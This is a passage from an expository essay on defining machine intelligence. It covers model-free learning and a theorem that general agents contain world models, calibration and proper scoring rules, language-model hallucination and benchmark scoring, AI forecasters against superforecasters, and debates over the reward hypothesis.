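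In return, the method lets us prove general statements about intelligence, which is what Carnap meant by fruitfulness. For example, Alexander considers a team that follows one member if the first observation is an even number and the other if it is odd. Replacing both members with more intelligent ones always produces a more intelligent team. However, the team always ranks equal to one of its members, even if each performs very badly in the environments that the other handles well. That is hard to accept in a measure of general intelligence, because the team can do things that neither member can do alone.

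## Whether acting well requires a predictive model

Solomonoff's account of intelligence and Legg and Hutter's describe the same ability if earning reward in many situations always involves forecasting. But if an agent can do well without knowing what its actions lead to, the accounts describe different abilities, and a single definition may not cover both. The three-part rule assumes that forecasting is always involved, because an agent following it chooses each action by forecasting the outcomes.

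### Learning what to do without a map

The best argument that acting well and predicting are separate abilities is *model-free learning*, in which an agent learns which actions bring reward without learning what situations they lead to. Suppose a mouse must turn left at one junction and right at the next to reach some cheese, which gives a reward of 8. With Q-learning, the mouse keeps a number for each turn at each junction, starting at 0. After every turn, it moves that turn's number halfway towards the sum of the reward it just received and the highest number at the place it has reached. The first successful trip changes only the number for the right turn at the second junction, from 0 to 4. On the second trip, the number for the left turn at the first junction rises to 2, because the highest number at the next junction is now 4. Both numbers eventually approach 8, and the mouse runs straight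 to the cheese.

These numbers estimate future reward, so they are forecasts of a kind, but they can't be used to predict anything else, such as that a left turn leads to the second junction. If the mouse gets thirsty and there is water down another corridor, it has to learn a new set of numbers, whereas a mouse with a map could work out the new route at once.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents don't need such maps, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it. Model-free systems have since learned a wide range of tasks. In Legg and Veness's tests, Q-learning ranked just behind MC-AIXI, which does build a model. But each test environment had one fixed way of earning reward, so an agent never had to change goals as the thirsty mouse does.

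### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to pursue enough different goals must have learned a predictive model, however its designers trained it.

Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to eventually reach any state from any other, which rules out Hutter's heaven and hell example. It must also choose its actions without randomness.

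A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent receives the goal as an input, as in Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence.

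The agent needn't be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, it only has to meet a *regret bound*:

*P*(success) ≥ (1 − *δ*) × the highest probability of success that any policy could achieve

*δ* is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best policy. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a *δ* of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

A world model, in this theorem, is an estimate of the probability *p* of each possible next state after each action in each state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate *p̂* for which

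| *p̂* − *p* | ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting these estimates. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it, and we want to estimate that probability from the robot's choices. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways, each requiring a first turn and then ten pushes on the door. If it turns left first, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it turns right first, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. The robot can always get back to the door, so after the first turn its success depends only on how the door behaves. Its first turn therefore shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

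| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | First turn of a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left |

The robot switches at *k* = 3, so we estimate the probability as 3/10. It would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pushes, that range narrows to about 0.296 to 0.306. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces the whole model.

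The answer is less certain if the robot is less competent. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could also turn left at *k* = 2, because 0.383 is more than 60% of 0.617. We might then estimate the probability as 0.2.

Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. For this door, with 20 pushes, the theorem limits the error to 0.10 if the failure rate is zero and to 0.32 if it is 0.9. With 2,000 pushes, these limits fall to 0.010 and 0.032. When the failure rate is low and the goals are long, the error shrinks faster, roughly as *δ*/√*n* plus 1/*n*.

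One can object that these goals amount to questions about probabilities. A robot that only has to get through the door can keep pushing until it opens, without knowing the odds. The proof requires competence at only a small set of goals, roughly equal in number to their depth, but these are exactly the goals that reveal the odds. Still, ordinary goals often require comparing probabilities too. The maintenance robot has to weigh its chance of completing the repairs against its chance of finding an engineer.

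### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. With 500 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for goals up to a depth of 10 and 0.155 for goals up to a depth of 600. With 10,000 steps, the errors were 0.066 and 0.031.

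The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. A low average failure rate seems to be enough for the procedure to work, at least in a small environment.

However, these agents already planned with an explicit model, which the researchers hid from the procedure. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's model can be recovered from its choices, but it doesn't test whether model-free agents develop one. Richens and colleagues cite other researchers who looked inside model-free networks and found signs of planning, which is more direct evidence.

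### Agents the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals for their next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices can't be used to narrow down any single transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, for example, every choice would be equally good whatever those effects were.

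It also leaves out specialists like the mouse, which pursue one goal however many steps it takes. An agent that meets the regret bound can still make large relative errors in estimating the probabilities of very rare events. For example, most goals don't require the agent to know whether a door opens once in a million pushes or once in ten million.

This limits what the theorem implies for universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter test an agent in many environments, each with its own reward, while Richens and colleagues consider one environment with many goals. Goertzel's score is closer to the theorem's setup. Richens and Everitt had proved in 2024 that an agent must learn what causes what if it adapts to enough changes in its environment. An agent that only switches goals within one environment needs to learn less, because it needn't know which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

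The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. An impossibly large table of stored answers would contain a world model in this sense if it met the regret bound, because the procedure uses only the agent's choices. The theorem therefore links acting well to having information about consequences, but not necessarily to predicting them.

Even so, the result from Richens and colleagues is stronger than two older ones. According to them, the *good regulator theorem* of 1970 shows only that a system's controller acts without randomness, and the controller could take the same action in every state. The theorem was supposed to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 assigns beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are consistent enough. Those beliefs may be false, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the environment's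 actual probabilities.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent can't avoid learning this much by sometimes choosing at random, provided its failure rate is below ½. The argument fails at ½ because a robot that tossed a coin to choose its first turn would meet the bound without knowing anything about the door. Random choice makes the estimates less precise. In one of Cifuentes's examples, with a true probability of 0.35, 20 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, the estimate could be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

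For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the 30% door, a perfect robot would rather aim for three failures in a row (probability 0.343) than for one success, but would rather aim for one success than for four failures in a row (0.240). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the door's success probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

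Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see which state it is in. The result holds even if all states look identical, because the goals have no time limit. After its first turn, the robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It only has to know which alternative was more likely to begin with. It can succeed without realizing it, because the goals refer to real states that it can't see.

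This makes the extension less relevant to practical agents than it sounds. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the hidden probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent had to be quick, and most useful tasks have some deadline.

### What counts as a world model

The argument is harder to settle because people use "world model" to mean different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) says the term is still loosely defined. It can refer to a model that predicts the effects of actions, a video generator, a learned simulator, or a model that produces observations and actions together. One can even regard a policy as implicitly containing a model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) says usage also varies by field. In computer vision, the term often means a system that generates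 consistent video or 3D scenes. In reinforcement learning, it means knowledge of how states change, which lets an agent predict outcomes before acting.

Richens and colleagues use "model" in the reinforcement-learning sense, but they don't require the model to be a separate component. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the complaint in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) that current language-model agents have only implicit, fragmented world models. These models are hard to inspect or update because they are spread across the network's weights, prompts, tools and controlling software.

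*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models, and describes a language model trained to simulate the environments in which software agents work. Richens and colleagues likewise see their result as a reason to build explicit models, since an agent has to learn one anyway. But one could also conclude that there is less need to build in a model if a capable model-free agent will learn one anyway. Explicit models may still be easier to check or quicker to learn, but the theorem doesn't cover either point.

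### Does prediction produce action?

The theorem shows that competent action implies predictive information. The converse is false, since a system can predict very well without being able to act. Zhu gives the example of models that predict the next frame of a video. Such a model may predict that a door will open but not which motor commands would make a robot open it. It also averages over what the people in its training videos tended to do, so it can't compare the effects of different actions.

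A predictor trained on records that include actions does better. Zhu splits its forecast into two parts:

*P*(action, next observation | history) = *P*(action | history) × *P*(next observation | history, action)

The first part is a policy, and the second predicts what the action will do. Predicting everything therefore yields the policy of whoever produced the data. A model trained on beginners' chess games would choose beginners' moves, even if it could predict exactly how those moves would lose.

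*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an idealized agent that acts better by predicting its own actions. Unlike AIXI, which treats its own policy as outside the world it predicts, this agent uses hypotheses that describe whole universes including itself, so it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. This can change its decisions, for example when it plays against an exact copy of itself and treats its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

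In the simplest version, the agent adds up, for each possible action, the immediate reward it expects and the later reward it expects if it behaves as it predicts. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose it is at the bottom of the playground slide with two steps left. Resting earns 1 per step, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down from the top earns 16. If the agent predicts that it would slide with probability 0.5 once it reached the top, climbing is worth 8 and resting twice is worth 2, so it climbs. At the top it slides, because sliding earns the most, and it learns to predict that it will slide. If it had started with a probability of 0.1, climbing would have been worth only 1.6, so it would have stayed at the bottom and learned nothing about how it behaves at the top.

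Looking two steps ahead would avoid this trap. Under certain assumptions, agents of this kind eventually act as if they were planning indefinitely far ahead, because their predictions of their own actions come to reflect earlier planning. Their predictions become accurate if they start by giving some weight to the true universe, which includes themselves. This condition is hard to meet because changing an agent's hypotheses also changes its actions, which it has to predict.

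Even this agent needs rewards to choose between actions. If it only did what it predicted it would do, nothing would make it improve.

### Prediction first, then reward

Developers of language models combine the two in sequence. They first train a network to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a large amount of text. The network can already act at this point by writing an answer or a command, but it tends to produce whatever its training text makes likely. Developers then let it attempt tasks and reward good results, which makes similar attempts more likely. This second stage is usually model-free. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* criticizes the practice for treating the predictor only as a starting point for the policy, when the agent could use it to anticipate a changing future.

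The success of this method is evidence that prediction provides much of what an agent needs and that reward adds something more. It doesn't clearly show whether predicting and acting well are separate abilities, because the training text describes people pursuing goals and the results, so a network that learns to predict it also learns a good deal about how to act. Zhu adds that predicting plausible text doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long periods.

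Zhu describes Fast-WAM, a robotics system trained to predict both future video frames and actions. It can choose actions without generating the future frames, and it performs about as well as systems that generate both. Learning to predict may therefore help an agent even if it makes no explicit forecast when it acts.

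## What calibration adds to a forecast and to a choice

An agent can know what its actions might lead to and still be wrong about how likely each result is. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts are calibrated.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Useful forecasts must also have *sharpness*, meaning they depart from the base rate (the overall frequency of rain). *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. A common principle, which Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues proposed in 2007, is to make forecasts as sharp as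 possible while keeping them calibrated.

### Three rain forecasters

Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Forecaster A always says 50%. B says 90% on 50 days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which are wet. C divides the days the same way but says 100% and 0%.

The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of rain and *o* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is the average of −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. This is the loss used earlier for Solomonoff's predictor. Lower is better for both scores.

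| Forecaster | Calibration error | Sharpness | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Infinite |

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between a forecast and how often it rained after that forecast. Sharpness is the average squared distance between the forecasts and the base rate. Always stating the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.25, and a calibrated forecaster's score is 0.25 minus sharpness. C is sharper than B but no better at telling wet days from dry ones, so C's score is reduced by the same 0.16 as B's, then raised by 0.01 for overconfidence. The logarithmic score penalizes C much more heavily because C gave zero probability to ten results that then happened.

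C's mistake is easy to correct. Anyone who knows C's record can read 100% as 90% and 0% as 10%, which gives B's forecasts. Nobody can correct A's forecasts this way, because they contain no information about which days will be wet.

### Why honesty gets the best score

Both scores are *proper scoring rules*, under which forecasters expect to do best by stating their actual probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *q* but says *p*. The expected Brier score is

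*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only (*p* − *q*)² depends on what the forecaster says, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. The logarithmic score also has its best expected value at *p* = *q*.

Other plausible rules reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and *o*, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

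Proper scoring rules began in meteorology, and economists now use them to find out what people believe, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Calculating these scores requires only the forecasts and the outcomes, whereas Gamez's measure of intelligence compares forecasts with the actual probabilities, which are rarely available outside a simulation.

### The price of an umbrella

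Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 5 and getting soaked is a loss of 100. Carrying one is then worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 5%. A and B both carry one every day, for a total loss of 500 each. C carries one on 50 days, for a loss of 250, but gets soaked on five of the others, which brings the total to 750. C's loss is 50% higher than A's, even though C's Brier score is much better. B also forecasts better than A but has the same loss.

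The results change with the cost of carrying the umbrella:

| Cost of carrying | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 750 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 60 | 5,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 95 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,250 |

Forecast quality and decision quality can therefore come apart in a single kind of decision. They come back together when we average over many kinds. If the cost of carrying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the average daily expense is

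100 × (Brier score + base rate) / 2

This can be shown by counting a soaking as an expense of 1. An agent with forecast *p* carries the umbrella when it costs less than *p*, which adds *p*²/2 to the average expense, and this is the only expense if the day is dry. On a wet day, the agent also gets soaked in the remaining 1 − *p* of cases, which brings the average to (1 − *p*)²/2 + ½. The average expense is therefore half that day's Brier score, plus ½ if it rains.

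A's average is 37.5, B's is 29.5 and C's is 30, the same order as their Brier scores. Someone with one umbrella only needs the forecast to fall on the right side of one threshold, but someone who faces every possible cost has a reason to want probabilities that are accurate across the whole range.

### How much accuracy an agent needs

Of the three accounts, universal induction offers the strongest guarantee. Solomonoff's forecasts converge to the true probabilities for any computable source, so they eventually become calibrated and as sharp as the source allows.

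Legg and Hutter's score depends on forecasts only through the actions they lead to. In the bet on 01010101, which costs 0.6 and pays 1, forecasts of 0.61 and 0.996 earn the same reward. But the score covers many environments with different payoffs, and an error that is harmless in one may change the action in another. Richens and colleagues used a similar variety of goals to infer a robot's probabilities from its choices.

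Calibration doesn't guarantee reward either. AIXI with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior could have an excellent forecasting record and still miss out on reward, because it never tests its forecasts about the actions it wrongly avoids.

### Logical induction

Real reasoners also can't work out everything that follows from what they know. The definition of π determines its trillionth digit, but someone with no time to calculate it may sensibly give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of 10%. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a probability of 1 for every statement that can be proved.

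Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a weaker standard that a computer can meet. Their algorithm gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps revising these probabilities. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. At a probability of 50%, anyone may buy or sell a share for 50 cents, as they explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently) and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

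Suppose that each day the system prices the statement "this digit of π is a 7" for a new digit that is too far along to calculate in time. If it keeps setting the price at 30 cents while a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s, a trader who sells one share a day will make 20 cents a day on average. A logical inductor can't be exploited like this forever, so its prices must become calibrated, which here means settling near 10 cents unless the digits can be predicted efficiently.

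Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from the same criterion. A logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. In the limit, its beliefs become consistent and strictly dominate Solomonoff's prior. Roughly, this means they give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the weight that his prior gives it, but the reverse does not hold.

This standard is useful for bounded reasoners because it requires them to find only the patterns that an efficient method could exploit. But it rules out only unlimited profits, so a logical inductor can set bad prices for a very long time before they improve. An agent that must decide soon may get little help from a guarantee that holds only in the limit. Like Solomonoff's predictor, a logical inductor needs an evaluation measure before it can choose an action.

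### What training does to calibration

The first stage of a language model's training minimizes the logarithmic score, which is proper, so we would expect the model's predictions to be fairly well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Confidence matched accuracy closely after the first stage, but much less closely after further training that included rewards based on human preferences.

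Developers had a reason to accept some loss of calibration. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that good text predictors will make up facts even under ideal conditions, and that later training reduces this but also makes them less calibrated. If a model has no information about somebody's birthday, a calibrated prediction spreads its probability over the whole year, so any date the model samples will probably be wrong.

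Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to errors in general:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / plausible errors) − *δ*

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid statements from errors in an even mixture of the two. The term *δ* measures one kind of miscalibration. For birthdays the middle term is small, since each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. A model whose probabilities don't separate right dates from wrong ones must therefore make errors or become miscalibrated, for example by always answering "I don't know" when that answer is rare in its training text.

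A model with a good forecast can still decline to guess. Writing down a particular date is an action, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests encourage it by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four of them right and scores 64. If each wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only above 75% confidence, and the guesser's score would fall to −44. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for made-up facts won't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

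Newer measurements suggest that the problem persists. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested several families of models on mathematics using *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Forecaster C's error would be 0.1. Every model's error was above 0.3, mostly because of overconfidence, and rewarding models for answers that a program could check made calibration worse. These results can be consistent with GPT-4's good early calibration, because choosing one of four letters is close to what the first stage of training teaches a model to do, and judging a long solution is a different task.

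One remedy is to put a proper score into the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer. In the simplest version, the model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model says so, its expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

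This rises with *p*, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty wouldn't always have this effect. With natural logarithms, an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.23, so the model would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that its method improves both calibration and accuracy, whereas ordinary reward training harms calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, however, finds that existing methods of training both together noticeably reduce performance. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a possible obstacle to calibration training. A model that starts out stating nearly the same confidence every time rarely tries other values,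 so it can't learn which ones earn more reward. First teaching the model a wider range of confidence levels, based on its own sampled answers, improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

### AI against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its questions cover only events whose outcomes are still unknown, so the answers can't be in a model's training data, as Epoch AI points out. Each round has 250 questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and 250 that a program generates from databases that include share prices and economic statistics.

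Results appear on the Brier Index, for which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

100 × (1 − √(average Brier score))

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, while B would score 70 and C about 68. A difficulty adjustment gives forecasters more credit on market questions where the market price was far from the outcome.

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of every model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.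 Its performance did not differ significantly from that of the superforecasters (*p* = 0.41). By 11 August, it led them by 76.6 to 75.6 on market questions, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*.

This comparison has some weaknesses. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone with little opportunity to update. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

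The market questions also come with a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that copying this price would score 70.93, and that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters seem to have improved on the price, although neither result is significant after correcting for the number of entries tested.

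Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. In September 2025, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90% at one point. The superforecasters were right, but a single success can't show that their certainty was justified, since C is also right nine times out of ten.

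The forecasting platform Metaculus collects new human forecasts for each of its tournaments. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions without the bots seeing their answers. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of ten leading bots into another. A negative score means the bot team did worse than the professional team.

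| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figure, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Individual professionals still have an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in a separate contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, a bot was in first place on 20 August and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

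The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional forecasting questions. One remaining challenge he lists is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An agent choosing between actions needs conditional forecasts.

### A means to success

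Calibration can't define intelligence by itself, because forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which days will be wet. Calibration also ranks A above C, even though C has learned something about the weather and pays less on average over the full range of umbrella costs. A definition based on prediction can instead use a proper scoring rule, which measures calibration and sharpness together.

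A definition based on success doesn't need a separate requirement for calibration either. Errors in an agent's probabilities already lower its score wherever they lead to worse actions, and an agent with many different goals will face more of those cases. Calibration is therefore best seen as a means to success that agents need more as they become more general.

Calibration matters most when one system makes the forecast and somebody else makes the decision. A weather service doesn't know how inconvenient an umbrella is for each listener, so it can't tell which errors are harmless. A language model giving advice is often in the same position. This is a good reason to demand calibration from such systems, but it doesn't show that an overconfident one is unintelligent, since a simple correction may be enough to turn C's forecasts into B's.

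## Where the objective comes from

The accounts disagree about where an agent's goal comes from. In Legg and Hutter's score, the environment supplies it as a reward. Goertzel's agent receives it as an input, and Solomonoff's predictor works without one. The computer scientist John McCarthy made goals part of his definition of intelligence, which he called "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

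### Is reward enough?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number the agent receives. If this *reward hypothesis* is right, a definition based on reward can cover every goal.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that pursuing almost any one reward in a rich enough world will produce perception, language, planning and the other abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects may have to understand tides, persuade people to help, or build a corporation. A designer could also reward an ability directly, for example by giving a reward for each grammatical sentence,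 but they argue that abilities will appear without such rewards.

If Silver and colleagues are right that many goals demand the same abilities, a definition of intelligence needn't specify which goal an agent has, though it must still include some goal. They reject prediction as a full account of intelligence because it provides no way to choose actions. They also doubt that learning from recorded data is enough, since a large dataset about squirrels gathering nuts probably won't show how to build a nut harvester.

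The best example in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, which received a reward only for winning or losing each game of Go. It learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. Go is a very small environment, though, and the paper doesn't guarantee how long an agent would need in a larger one. Language models got much of their ability from predicting text before developers rewarded them for anything. This suggests that reward alone isn't the quickest route, though it doesn't refute the hypothesis that reward is sufficient.

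### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that agents maximize reward but deny that one number can represent it. Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can combine several objectives by giving each a weight. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some compromises. Suppose a taxi can drive in three ways:

| Driving style | Safety | Speed |
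|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Fast | 0 | 10 |

With equal weights, the cautious and fast styles each score 5 and the balanced one scores 4. Any other weights that add up to 1 raise one of those 5s, so the balanced style never scores highest. But a passenger who wants the worse of the two figures to be as high as possible would choose the balanced style.

This case is easy to fix, because the reward could be the smaller of the two figures, which is still one number. Strict priorities, where any gain in safety matters more than any gain in speed, are harder to express as one number. A large enough weight on safety works if safety comes in fixed steps and speed has a limit, but no single number can represent the ordering if safety can vary continuously.

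Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards help an agent to change goals. The model-free mouse, for example, could have gone straight to the water when it got thirsty if it had been learning about food and water separately. They add that brains seem to work this way, since the value an animal puts on food depends on how hungry it is. A single reward could also account for hunger, so this is evidence about how evolution built brains, not evidence that a single reward couldn't work. They also worry about safety, because the pebble collector reminds them of the paperclip maximizer, and they would rather have explicit objectives for safety and ethics that people can inspect and adjust.

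Goertzel proposes measuring joy, growth, choice and resource use alongside goal achievement, but it may then no longer be possible to rank agents. If one agent achieves more and another uses fewer resources, neither is more intelligent overall until somebody decides how much each objective matters.

### Tasks that rewards can't express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no *Markov* reward can express, meaning a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. They imagine Alice trying to convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone.

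Suppose Bob walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and presses one button on every visit. Alice wants him to press a different colour in each room, and doesn't mind which colour he presses where. The two good habits, red–green and green–red, together use each of the four buttons once, and so do the two bad habits, red–red and green–green. Both pairs therefore earn the same total reward. If each good habit earns 10 per round trip, the bad habits must average 10 as well, so at least one of them earns 10 or more.

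Another such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. To test how common this problem is, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also found an efficient algorithm that produces a reward for a task whenever one exists. But a task that Alice can express in each of two environments may need a different reward function in each, which matters for a definition that covers many environments.

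Alice can get around the problem in the two rooms. If Bob's situation includes the last colour he pressed, she can pay him for every change of colour. She could also use two numbers, counting red and green presses separately, and require at least one of each per round trip. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several components can capture any set of policies that don't involve chance.

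Universal intelligence largely avoids this difficulty, because Legg and Hutter's environments can base a reward on everything that has happened so far. An environment could therefore set Bob's task.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies which goals a Markov reward can express. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles that lead to different histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms.

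- Completeness: given any two options, the goal favours one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
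- Temporal indifference: putting the same experience in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor, whatever the futures are.

With all five, the value *u* of a history that starts with step *t* and continues with *h* is

*u*(*t*, *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward for the first step and *γ*(*t*), a number between 0 and 1, is the fixed factor. Alice's task breaks the last axiom because she prefers green next if Bob has just pressed red, and red if he has just pressed green. Multiplying a preference by *γ*(*t*) can shrink it but can't reverse it.

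Limits on averages violate the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest fares it can get while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. Steady driving earns 5 with a safety score of 0, and reckless driving earns 10 with a score of −1, so the firm prefers steady driving. A day of training earns nothing but has a safety score of 2. If the firm tosses a coin between training and one of the other options, the average is 2.5 in fares and 1 in safety with steady driving, and 5 in fares and 0.5 in safety with reckless driving. Both now satisfy the limit, so the firm switches to reckless driving.

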